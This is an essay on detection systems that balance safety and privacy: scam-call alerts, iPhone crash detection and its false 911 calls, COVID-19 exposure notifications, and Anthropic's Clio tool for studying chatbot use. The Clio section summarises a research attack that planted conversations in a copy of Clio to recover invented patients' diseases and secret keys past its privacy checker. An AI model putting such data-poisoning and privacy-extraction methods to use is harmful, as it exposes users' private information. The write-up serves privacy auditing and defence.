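South Korean phone companies have published figures for similar services, but they are hard to interpret. LG Uplus reported 95% accuracy and about 5,500 detections a month, according to GSMA's *Real time On device Vishing Detection and Anti DeepVoice Protection* (2025). KT reported 91.6% accuracy after analysing 14.6 million call records in the first half of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection*. If accuracy means the share of all calls judged correctly, KT misjudged about 1.2 million calls in six months, and a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99% if one call in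 a hundred were a scam. KT probably meant something narrower. Its earlier figure of 90.3% covered only 1,528 calls whose nature could be verified, according to the telecoms site Commsrisk, which praised KT for admitting to false positives.

In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025), three of the five language models tested detected every scam call. But when the models assessed simulated calls in progress, only 70% to 77% of most models' alarms were correct, compared with 95% to 100% for finished calls. A live warning has to come before the victim pays, when the software has only part of the conversation to assess. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested a newer system on 76 harmless conversations that began like scams. The system raised five false alarms (6.6%) and had the most trouble with wrong-number conversations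 that continued after the mistake.

A wrong alert makes someone briefly suspicious of an innocent caller, so these error rates may be tolerable. A correct alert can save a lot of money. Google describes an IT professional in California who got a warning during a call that seemed to come from his bank. He hung up, checked his account and found no fraudulent charge. But he was already the sort of person who would check. A caller who has persuaded someone that her savings are in danger may also persuade her to dismiss the alert.

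SK Telecom, another Korean company, has tried to solve this by alerting people other than the user. DigitalToday's *SKT adds family care feature to A.Dot Phone to alert guardians* reports that since April 2026 the company's phone app has been able to notify up to ten guardians when it suspects a scam call. The user registers relatives or friends in advance, and they don't need the app or the same phone company. Letting users choose their guardians avoids the main problem with Apple's notice to parents, at least when they choose freely. A daughter can call her father while the scammer is still talking to him. She may also be alerted to calls that turn out to be harmless, but he has agreed to that.

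### How a phone calls for help

Someone unconscious in a wrecked car can't respond to a warning. In September 2022 Apple introduced crash detection on the iPhone 14 and that year's Apple Watches. The software looks for a combination of signs, including violent deceleration, a sudden change in speed, the noise of an impact and the change in cabin pressure when airbags inflate. Apple's watches could already detect a hard fall and call for help if the wearer then stayed still for about a minute.

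After an apparent crash, the device displays a message and sounds an alarm. If the owner doesn't respond within 20 seconds, it sends an automated voice message to the nearest 911 centre, according to KSL's *Dispatchers get accidental 911 calls from skiers because of iPhone crash technology*. The message says that the owner has had a severe crash or a hard fall and gives the location. It doesn't reveal where the owner was going or who they had been talking to.

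Few people object to automatic crash calls on privacy grounds, probably because the person being monitored is also the person the call may save. The emergency dispatcher is also much less likely than a parent or partner to use the information against her. The weak point is the countdown before the call. If the owner doesn't respond, the device calls for help on the assumption that she is badly hurt, but she may have missed the alert because her phone is deep in a ski jacket.

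### False calls from the ski slopes

False calls began within weeks. Roller coaster riders at Kings Island, an amusement park in Ohio, set off 12 calls to the local emergency centre in three weeks, according to *WCPO* (2022). More followed when the ski season opened, some set off by skiers who had fallen and others by skiers who had only stopped. Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023) describes how a device could register a chairlift ride and a run downhill as a car journey, and a sudden stop as a crash.

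| Dispatch centre | False automated calls | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Warren County, Ohio | 12 | Three weeks in autumn 2022 |
| Summit County, Colorado | More than 70 | Christmas weekend 2022 |
| Pitkin County, Colorado | 15 to 20 a day | Winter 2022–23 |
| Cook County, Minnesota | 155 | From 1 December, during the same winter |

The Pitkin figure comes from KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023). None of those calls from the slopes had been a real emergency, according to iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing*. Dispatchers tried to call the owners back, but many didn't answer. Those who did were often apologetic and enjoying their day, said Trina Dummer, who ran the Summit County centre, in The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. She also said the calls were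 diverting "essential resources" from people who needed them.

The Minnesota count comes from FOX 29's *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. Cook County has about 5,200 permanent residents and only one dispatcher on duty at a time, who is also responsible for the inmates in the jail. The sheriff estimated that the false calls had taken nearly 30 hours of work, or about 12 minutes each.

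At that rate, a thousand false calls would take about 190 hours of dispatchers' time, which is well worth spending to save even one life. But the work falls heavily on a few small counties, and a county with one dispatcher can't easily handle it. Emergency centres answer calls in the order they arrive, so a false alarm can also delay help for someone having a heart attack. The detector protects the skier who carries the phone, but its mistakes mostly burden dispatchers and other people in danger.

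Apple updated the software twice at the end of 2022, in iOS 16.1.2 and watchOS 9.2, and sent four employees to watch Summit County's dispatchers for a day. In MacRumors' *Apple responds to false Crash Detection report* (2023), a company spokesperson said the updates were meant to reduce false calls and that crash detection had already helped to save "several lives". The claim about lives saved is plausible but much vaguer than the counties' counts. Summit County still received more than 70 false calls over the Christmas weekend, after both updates had come out, although many skiers may not have installed them. According to Android Authority, some resorts put up signs asking visitors to update their devices or turn the feature off. Turning it off spares dispatchers false calls, but skiers who forget to turn it back on won't have crash detection on the drive home.

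Dispatchers in Grand County, Colorado, also adapted. The sheriff told The Colorado Sun that they could often tell when a call wasn't a real emergency, and didn't call back unless something else suggested trouble. Google wanted to prevent the same habit among its own users. Not calling back saves time, but the more often dispatchers dismiss automated messages, the greater the risk that they will dismiss one about a real emergency. They are in much the same position as Koplin's second walker, who hears a cry from a river where pranksters have raised false alarms before.

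### Telling the user or telling a rescuer

The two kinds of detector differ most in what happens when the user does nothing. After an apparent crash, the device calls an emergency centre if the driver ignores its alarm, whereas nobody else learns about a blurred picture that a child ignores. When only the user is warned, as with COVID-19 exposure alerts, false alarms place almost no burden on anyone else. But such a warning doesn't help people who can't act on it, and they may be in the greatest danger.

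Apple's countdown combines the two approaches by warning the user before it calls for help. Lengthening it would give skiers more time to notice a false alarm but delay help for drivers who had crashed. The same method wouldn't work for blurred nude pictures, because a child who doesn't respond may have put the phone down, and the person alerted may be the cause of the danger. Alerting a rescuer makes most sense when silence is good evidence of danger and the rescuer is unlikely to have caused it, as is usually the case in a crash.

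## COVID-19 exposure alerts

In May 2020 Apple and Google launched what became the largest system for warning people of a danger without telling the authorities who had met whom. A phone alerted its owner if she had recently spent time near someone who later tested positive for COVID-19, without identifying that person. As with Apple's nudity warnings, only the user received the alert, but a phone couldn't detect this danger by itself because the evidence was another person's test result.

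Health authorities normally find such people through contact tracing, in which staff ask each patient whom they have been near. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer et al., 2020) explains why interviews weren't enough. Interviews require many trained staff, and a patient can't name the strangers who sat near her on a bus. Speed also mattered, because about half of all transmission was thought to happen in the two or three days before symptoms. A central record of everybody's encounters would have solved both problems, but it would also have let the state see whom each citizen met.

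### How two phones detect an exposure

Troncoso and colleagues, a group of mostly European academics, called their alternative DP-3T. It came in three versions, and the Apple and Google framework is very similar to one of them. Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) describes how the framework works:

1. **Keys.** Each phone generates a new random key every day. From the key it computes 144 identifiers, one for each ten-minute interval.
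2. **Broadcasting.** The phone broadcasts the current identifier by Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and changes it about every 15 minutes so that nobody can follow the phone.
3. **Listening.** Other phones nearby store the identifiers they receive, with the signal strength, for about two weeks.
4. **Uploading.** A user who tests positive can upload her recent daily keys to a server. The keys of people who never test positive stay on their phones.
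5. **Matching.** Every phone regularly downloads the uploaded keys, recomputes their identifiers and looks for them among those it has stored.

The computation in the first step works in only one direction. If $K$ is a value derived from the day's key and $j$ is the number of the interval, then

$$\text{identifier}_j = \text{AES}(K, j)$$

where AES is a standard encryption function. Anyone who has the day's key can compute all 144 identifiers, but someone who has recorded the identifiers can't work back to the key, or even tell that two of them came from the same phone.

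A match shows only that two phones were within radio range, so the app also needs a risk score. According to NHS's *Risk-scoring algorithm* (2020), the app for England and Wales counts each minute of contact within a metre in full and divides minutes at greater distances by the square of the distance in metres. The app then multiplies the total by a factor for how infectious the other person was that day. According to Institute for Disease Modeling's *COVID19 contact tracing app* (2023), this factor was 2.5 from two days before symptoms until three days after, 1 for the next six days, and zero otherwise.

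Suppose Asha and Ben sit 1.5 metres apart on a train for 20 minutes on Monday. Asha falls ill on Wednesday, tests positive and uploads her keys. That night Ben's phone downloads them and finds that it stored two of her identifiers on Monday. His score is 20 ÷ 1.5² × 2.5, or about 22. Suppose the alert threshold is 3.75, which is the score for 15 minutes at two metres with a factor of 1 instead of 2.5. Ben gets an alert, but a passenger who sat four metres from Asha for the same 20 minutes scores 3.1 and doesn't. The server has received some random numbers from Asha's phone and nothing from Ben's, and the health service won't know about Ben unless he contacts it.

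In practice, distance estimates are much less certain, because signal strength also depends on the surroundings and on where people carry their phones. Health authorities set the alert threshold and could change it. As with Apple's nudity filter, loosening it warned more people but gave officials no new information about anyone.

### What the alert gives away

Every exposure alert reveals that somebody nearby has tested positive, and sometimes that is enough to identify the person. In *High level privacy and security design for NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, Levy (2020) gives the example of Alice, who sees only her family and her carer, Chris. If her family is well and she gets an alert, she knows that Chris is probably infected. Levy suggested that the app could suppress alerts to people with so few contacts. This would protect Chris's privacy, but Alice would not learn that she was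 at risk.

Other leaks come from the decentralised design. Because every phone downloads the infected users' keys, someone with a modified app can record when he received each identifier and compare the times with a diary of whom he saw to work out who was infected. Somebody with Bluetooth receivers around a town could also reconstruct part of an infected person's past movements. Apple and Google's system uses a new key each day, so an observer can link only identifiers from the same day. The version of DP-3T with the smallest download, 36 bytes per patient, would have let people link identifiers over the whole infectious period. The most private version prevented linking but required phones to download 2,880 bytes per patient.

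*Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) argues that DP-3T leaks too much about infected people to the public, and protects them less well than the people who receive warnings because of them. Troncoso and colleagues replied that a determined user can attack any such system by registering many accounts and using each briefly, but conceded that centralised designs hide the time of an encounter better. These attacks take effort and expose only people the attacker has been near, whereas a central server may expose much of the population. Even so, a hostile neighbour may be a greater threat to an infected person than the health ministry is.

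### What governments wanted to know

By May 2020 Britain, France, Norway, Singapore and Australia had chosen centralised designs, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2020), while Germany, Switzerland, Austria, Italy and Estonia reportedly favoured decentralised ones. In a typical centralised system, an infected user uploads the identifiers her phone has received, not those it has sent, and the server works out whom to warn. The designs differed in how much else officials could learn.

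| Design | What an infected user uploads | What officials running the server could learn |
|---|---|---|
| DP-3T, Apple and Google | Her own random keys or codes | Nothing about whom she met |
| Britain's first NHS app | A log of the phones near hers | Which phones met, when, for how long and roughly how close, and their owners' postcode districts |
| PEPP-PT-NTK (Germany) and TraceTogether (Singapore) | A log of the phones near hers | Who met whom, under pseudonyms, and whom to warn; also any phone's movements, if someone records its signals |
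| ROBERT (French and German institutes) | The same log, sent through an anonymising network | Which pseudonymous users were exposed, and who met whom if the anonymising fails |
| DESIRE | Codes for individual encounters, sent anonymously | Which users were exposed, but not who met whom if the anonymising works |

Levy, the British security official who later defended client-side scanning, explained what this information was for. The first NHS app was meant to send warnings as soon as a user reported symptoms, possibly days before a test result. Relying on symptoms alone invites false reports, including malicious ones intended to shut a hospital by sending its staff home. A central server could spot suspicious patterns, and could tell a user's contacts that they no longer needed to isolate if none of them fell ill. It could also identify which kinds of encounter spread the virus and improve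 the risk score. Levy couldn't find a way to control malicious alerts in a decentralised system without requiring an authenticated test, which would delay warnings.

That is a serious argument, since people can die when a warning is delayed. Levy also thought that pseudonyms and postcode districts were not enough to identify anybody, and that the risk would come from adding more data. Troncoso and colleagues disagreed, because anyone who already knows part of a social network can match it to the pseudonymous one. Slaughter and May's *NHS COVID-19 app* quotes the UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, as saying that she would start with a decentralised system, but that a centralised one could have the same kind of protections.

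Singapore showed how those protections could fail without any hacking. On 4 January 2021 a minister, Desmond Tan, told parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*). The next day, other ministers said that the police had used the data once, in a murder case, and would use it only for very serious offences (Malay Mail, 2021). The government then admitted its "error in not stating" that the data was not exempt from the criminal code, and promised a law to restrict its use (MDDI, 2021, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*). Solving a murder is a good reason to want a list of the victim's contacts, but people had supplied the data to fight a disease, and only a change in the law could limit what else the state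 did with it. The police could not get such a list from a DP-3T server, because the server doesn't hold one.

### The evidence from England and Wales

Britain gave up its first app after a trial on the Isle of Wight and launched a decentralised one in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Chris Wymant, Luca Ferretti and colleagues evaluated its first three months in *Nature* in 2021. The privacy design left them with "very little data to work with", according to their co-author Kendall in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (2021), so they estimated the app's effect in two independent ways.

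One estimate, modelled from the number of alerts sent, was that the app prevented 284,000 cases (range 108,000 to 450,000). The other, based on comparing neighbouring areas that were similar except in how many people used the app, was 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000). Since 1.9 million cases were recorded in the period, the app would have prevented 13% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred on the first estimate and 24% on the second.

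The comparison of areas doesn't depend on guesses about how people responded to alerts, but people in areas where many install a health app may also be more careful in other ways. Matching similar neighbouring areas reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A change to the app on 29 October 2020 provided a partial check, because it produced 2.9 times as many alerts per infected user and the estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. This rise is stronger evidence in the comparison of areas than in the model, where it is almost automatic because the number of alerts is an input.

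Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the model to the app's whole first year. For each day they multiplied five quantities:

$$\text{cases averted} = N \times p \times t \times r \times c$$

Here *N* is the number of alerts, and *p* is the share of alerted people who were infected. *t* is the fraction of their infectious period between the alert and when they learned of the infection another way. *r* is the reduction in risky contacts because of the alert, and *c* is the number of later cases that would have followed from each infected person.

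The app would avert 10,000 × 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 8 = 1,440 cases if it sent 10,000 alerts, 6% of the recipients were infected, half of their infectious period remained, they reduced their contacts by 60%, and each infected person would otherwise lead to eight later cases. If they reduced their contacts by only 30%, the app would avert half as many cases.

Kendall and colleagues used their own figures to estimate that about seven million alerts averted a million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000), or roughly one death averted for every 730 alerts. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knew how people had responded to the alerts. The app couldn't check whether anyone stayed at home, and DP-3T's designers had deliberately ruled out policing its users. Based on limited survey data, Kendall and colleagues assumed that risky contacts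 fell by 60% before the Delta variant and 40% afterwards. These assumptions are plausible, but the estimate of lives saved depends on them.

In late 2020, 5–7% of alerted people reported a positive test. By that measure, more than nine in ten alerts were false alarms, but the 5–7% figure is too low because many infected people never took a test. Until spring 2021, an alert didn't qualify people without symptoms for a free laboratory test. The alerts did identify people at higher risk. Recently alerted users usually had more than three times the odds of testing positive that other users had, and 77 times in May 2021, when the virus was rare.

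A false alarm could make its recipient miss several days of work. In June and July 2021 the app sent so many alerts that newspapers reported a "pingdemic", and the number of users began to fall.

### Who the alerts didn't reach

An exposure alert requires both people to have the app. At the peak in June 2021, 29% of people over 16 in England and Wales had contact tracing switched on. If people mixed at random, both would have had it on in about 8% of encounters (0.29 × 0.29). Between 40% and 55% of users who reported a positive test agreed to warn their contacts, so about 3% to 5% of encounters could lead to an alert. The true share was probably higher, because people who use such apps tend to know each other. Even a small share matters in a growing epidemic, since preventing one infection also prevents those that would have followed.

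Many people could not receive exposure alerts because their phones did not support the system. Linux Foundation Public Health's *NHS COVID App* (2021) reports that about 71% of eligible adults had phones that could run it, which leaves out some 14 million people. Even if everyone with a suitable phone had taken part, half of all encounters between adults would have gone undetected. People without such phones still benefited when others isolated, but they got no warnings. Singapore offered small tokens as an alternative to the phone app.

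Australia's centralised app, COVIDSafe, achieved very little. Researchers in New South Wales compared it with ordinary contact tracing for every adult case from May to November 2020. According to *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*, the app found only 17 close contacts that the human tracers had missed, or 0.07% of all those recorded. It detected 15% of known close contacts, and only 39% of the people it flagged were close contacts. Just 22% of infected people used it, compared with 44% of the general population. By these figures, the tracers found some 24,000 contacts without the app, and they had to spend extra time sorting out its mistakes.

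COVIDSafe's failure is little evidence for or against decentralised alerts, but it weakens two common claims about them. Troncoso and colleagues expected that only apps with privacy built in would be widely accepted, yet COVIDSafe reached a larger share of the population than the British app. The Australian authorities could also see the contacts that infected users uploaded. This access didn't make the app effective, but it let researchers discover how badly the app worked.

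### The cost to public-health knowledge

The app in England and Wales was decentralised, so nobody knows how many of the people it alerted had also heard from a human tracer. Norway's first app pooled its users' contact data. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* (Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues, 2021) used millions of encounters among 12.5% of the country's adults to measure that app's performance directly. The study put the app's technical efficacy at 80% and estimated that at least 11% of the close contacts it discovered were people manual tracing couldn't have identified.

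DP-3T's designers had accepted this limitation in advance. They left out any way to find places where infections clustered, because that would have required location data, and argued that an untested warning system shouldn't also be used for research. They added that proximity records can't show who infected whom. But health authorities needed some data just to choose a sensible threshold.

Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes the companies' partial remedy. It let a health authority learn totals, such as how many phones had displayed an alert, without seeing any phone's answer. Users had to opt in. The phone recorded each answer as 1 or 0 and flipped it at random about once in 3,000 times. This gave the totals differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. The phone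 then split the answer into two random-looking numbers and sent them, through Apple or Google, to two servers run by separate organisations.

Suppose three phones have the answers 1, 0 and 1, and everyone keeps only the last digit of any sum. The phones send 7, 4 and 9 to the first server and 4, 6 and 2 to the second. Each pair adds up to the phone's answer. For example, 7 + 4 = 11, which becomes 1. Neither server's numbers alone reveal anything about the answers. The first server's total is 20, which becomes 0, and the second's is 12, which becomes 2. Adding these gives 2, the number of phones that displayed an alert. The real system used a modulus far larger than 10, and each phone also had to prove that its hidden answer was 0 or 1, so that nobody could distort the total by submitting a million.

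The privacy of individual answers depended on the two servers not pooling their numbers. In the United States, the non-profit ISRG built the system with Apple, Google, the research organisation MITRE and the National Cancer Institute (Geoghegan, 2022, *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*). Authorities could use the totals to adjust their thresholds, although people who opted in may not have been typical. But authorities couldn't learn from the totals whether a particular outbreak had started in a restaurant, or whether the people who received alerts had stayed at home.

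Apple and Google shut down exposure notifications on 18 September 2023, according to WeHealth's *Exposure Notifications*. DP-3T's designers had intended their system to disappear after the epidemic, with the server and phones deleting their data after 14 days.

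## Clio: studying chatbot use in aggregate

Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, wanted to know what people used Claude for, including uses that nobody had predicted, without having staff read millions of private chats. It wanted an overview much like the totals that Apple and Google gave health authorities, but in words as well as numbers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to do this, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights.

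Clio's research reports describe what many people have in common and leave out whatever would point to one of them. This is almost the opposite of a drug dog's alert, which points to one suitcase and reveals very little about the others. Clio can therefore reveal problems nobody thought to look for, which a detector with a fixed trigger can't do, but it also hides any single person who is in danger.

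### From one conversation to a group

Suppose Nadia, a 34-year-old nurse in Leeds, tells Claude that her husband Tom reads her phone and has said he will kill her if she leaves. She asks how to leave without him noticing. Anthropic then draws her conversation in a random sample of several hundred thousand.

A small, cheap version of Claude first reads the whole conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user was asking for. Its instructions are to use at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other identifying details. It might summarize Nadia's conversation as "The user asked for advice on leaving a controlling partner safely." Analysts can add other questions, such as what language the conversation is in.

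A second program turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. Clio then sorts the lists into groups with a standard method called k-means. The method starts with *k* points, assigns each summary to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its summaries, and repeats this until the groups settle. It is trying to make the following total as small as possible:

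$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - m_{g(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of numbers for summary $i$, and $m_{g(i)}$ is the centre of its group. If each summary had only two numbers, summaries at (1, 2), (2, 1), (8, 9) and (9, 8) would form two groups, with centres at (1.5, 1.5) and (8.5, 8.5). Anthropic keeps the real number of groups secret, because a spammer could use it to work out how much he could send without forming a group of his own.

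Clio next hides any group below a minimum size, called the aggregation threshold. It has one minimum for conversations and another for accounts, so a single person with hundreds of similar chats doesn't count as a group. A larger version of Claude then writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, using a sample of 50 summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It again has instructions to leave out private details. Finally, a model rates how well each description protects privacy, on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any description that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation.

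If 400 people in the sample asked for similar help, an analyst would see a title such as "Plan a safe exit from an abusive relationship" and the number 400. If only six did, Clio might discard the group or put Nadia's summary in a larger group about relationship advice. Either way, the analyst would not learn that a man in Leeds had threatened to kill his wife.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. A company with a tool like this can hardly argue that examining its users' conversations takes too much effort, so its case for not doing so has to rest on their privacy.

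### How well the groups and the privacy checks work

To test whether Clio's groups reflect what people talk about, Tamkin and colleagues used conversations whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad topics, then had Claude generate narrower ones and write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped these conversations without access to their topic labels, then matched each group to one of the 20 broad topics. It placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

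Tamkin and colleagues repeated the test with 19,488 invented conversations on 18 worrying topics, such as making illegal drugs or carrying out dangerous medical procedures at home. Accuracy fell to 84%. They attributed this partly to Claude's reluctance to write about such things, which made the test conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the topics. Both explanations are plausible, and 84% is good enough to show broad patterns, but Clio was less accurate on the material that matters most for safety.

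The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. A model checked the text at three stages for information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. It found such information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% (roughly 75) of the first summaries, and none of the final group descriptions.

That result is impressive, but it comes from Claude checking text that Claude wrote. Tamkin and colleagues tested the checker on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details, and it judged 98% of them correctly. The checker could still miss the same kinds of private details as the model that wrote the summaries, and the researchers acknowledge that the safeguards could fail together.

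The scale also measures only whether a text identifies somebody. The checker's instructions give a top score of 5 to a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts and self-harm, because it names nobody. This is the right rule for publishing statistics. It also means that an analyst can learn from Clio that some users are suicidal but, by design, can't find them.

### The version that leads back to accounts

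These protections apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes "a different version of Clio" that the company uses to enforce its rules. This version has no aggregation thresholds or final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. The versions differ because a minimum group size would hide a small ring of abusers, and because Anthropic has to identify an account to ban it.

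The safety version has mainly caught people who misuse Claude on a large scale. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that in late September 2024 the tool revealed a network of automated accounts generating spam to push websites up search rankings. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, so a system that judged them one at a time would have passed them all. Clio also grouped many accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and exposed others reselling access to Claude. In each case, authorised staff investigated the accounts before removing them. Anthropic said it took no automatic action based on Clio's groups.

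Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic staff used Clio to look for unexpected misuse in political conversations. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its other safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score how worrying each conversation was in a sample of 500,000, then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers had been flagging people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. They had also missed sexually explicit material when users asked Claude to translate it.

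None of this would help Nadia. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse. Removing the thresholds doesn't help much, because staff still begin with descriptions of groups, and a single conversation rarely shapes the description of its group. The worry scores come closer to what a rescuer would need. The scale gives possible self-harm a 4 and explicit threats of violence a 5, and notes that a 5 needs immediate review. But if staff read every high-scoring conversation, they would be using an ordinary classifier, much like the systems behind chatbot companies' reports to the police, with the usual false alarms.

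Clio is much better at measuring how common a problem is. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that requests breaking the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of them, or one in 50,000. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that misuse remained rare, even though about 10% of American conversations touched on politics on Election Day. Such figures can help a company decide how many people to employ to work on election abuse, but they don't identify the people responsible for it.

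The research version of Clio leaves out business customers, and the safety version leaves out trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a separate misuse detector for such organisations that keeps the data in cloud storage they control.

Anthropic has been open about having two versions, and it has good reasons for the second. Even so, Clio's thresholds give users a weaker kind of protection than the threshold in Apple's photo-matching plan, which Apple built into the cryptography. Clio's thresholds are settings that Anthropic turns off when it has a different purpose. The company's policy on who may see the results then protects users, but they can't check whether the company follows it.

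### An attack on a copy of Clio

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested whether the research version's safeguards would hold against a deliberate attack. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, not Anthropic's live system. They had Claude write 100 medical chats, each with an invented patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease, and mixed them one at a time into 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection. They tried to learn the patient's disease from Clio's descriptions of the groups.

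Their attacker had several advantages:

- He knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, as a friend or colleague might.
- He had a list of the diseases that the patient could have.
- He knew which models the system used and how large a group had to be.
- He could add conversations of his own to the data before Clio analysed it.
- He could read the finished descriptions, which companies sometimes publish.

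The attacker could either answer only when a description seemed to reveal the disease, or guess for every patient. Guessing from the patient's details without using Clio gave the right disease 22% of the time.

| Models running the copy | Patients for whom the attacker got a clear answer | Clear answers that were right | Right when he guessed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% | 81% |
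| Llama | 20% | 100% | 42% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 39% |

The study's headline figure of 65% comes from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen, a family of Chinese models. Clio itself runs on Claude, and the copy that used Claude leaked the least. That copy still revealed the illnesses of 17% of patients, and the attacker could be sure he was right.

The risk fell as the amount of data grew. An attacker who knew five symptoms got clear answers from the Claude copy for 26% of patients when each patient's chat was mixed with 1,000 others, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Anthropic's own studies usually cover more than 100,000 conversations, so the risk to any one user is probably below 2%. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a privacy system should protect everyone in the data, including the 2% who are still exposed.

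The most damaging result concerns Clio's final check. Annamalai and colleagues ran it on 163 group descriptions from the four copies that had revealed a patient's disease to the attacker. It flagged none and gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. Its explanations were that the descriptions contained no names, that age and gender are common facts, and that the symptoms were generic. These points are true, but a relative could still recognize a 47-year-old man from a description that includes his particular cough and cancer. Tamkin and colleagues' test relied on the same kind of check, so its finding of no private information is less reassuring.

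In a smaller test, the attack recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 invented chats about programming. Those chats included instructions for Claude to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the key easier to extract.

### Anthropic's reply, the outside audit and the pilot

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Annamalai's team doubted these measures would be enough and would prefer a formal guarantee, such as the research system Urania offers.

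Anthropic then gave outside researchers more access. In August 2026 it published the results of a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. A group at Stanford found that people had delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo in more than half of the conversations. Researchers at Oxford found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported early signs that newer models save programmers more time.

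The researchers wrote the questions and received only descriptions and counts. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that would help people break its rules, but had no other say over what they published. Its staff read every group description before passing it on. In each study, they removed or altered less than 5% of the descriptions, mostly because those explained how users had got round Claude's safeguards.

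Before releasing the data, Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the specialists had two weeks, the group descriptions and $1,000 in Claude credits. They couldn't identify any users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't consider this a breach of privacy, but said it would raise its minimum group sizes substantially in future studies.

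The audit and the attack on the copy tested different threats, so their results are compatible. The Imperial team tried to identify people from finished descriptions, as a curious stranger might, whereas Annamalai and colleagues' attacker had tampered with the data beforehand. Anthropic had considered this kind of tampering and set it aside, judging it possible but far too difficult for the reward. It announces the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough group and get past human reviewers.

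Annamalai and colleagues answer that the pilot weakens this defence, because outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. They also point out that people already flood Claude with automated conversations. Anthropic's own reports support this. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), for example, describes "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy Claude's abilities, often through networks of fraudulent accounts.

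Random sampling is the strongest part of Anthropic's defence. If a study includes one conversation in a thousand, an attacker would have to plant about 50,000 to get 50 into the sample, which a well-funded group could do. But the conversation he wants to expose still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled, and planting more doesn't improve those odds. A jealous husband who wants to know what his wife told Claude would almost certainly fail. The defence would be much weaker if Anthropic analysed every conversation, or if an attacker had thousands of possible victims and didn't care which of them he exposed.

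Privacy also made the research less reliable, as it did with Apple's nudity warnings and the British COVID-19 app. If a researcher words a question badly, Claude may sort conversations into misleading groups, and nobody can read the conversations to check. The three teams tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld one set of answers from the Oxford team because it suspected the question was badly worded.

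Clio's descriptions also tend to exaggerate harm. The instructions for naming groups slightly favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Anthropic warns that Clio may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". The published accuracy figures cover only conversation topics, and nobody has tested Clio in the same way on questions about users' feelings or Claude's conduct. A group called "users in severe distress" might therefore include many people who were only mildly upset.

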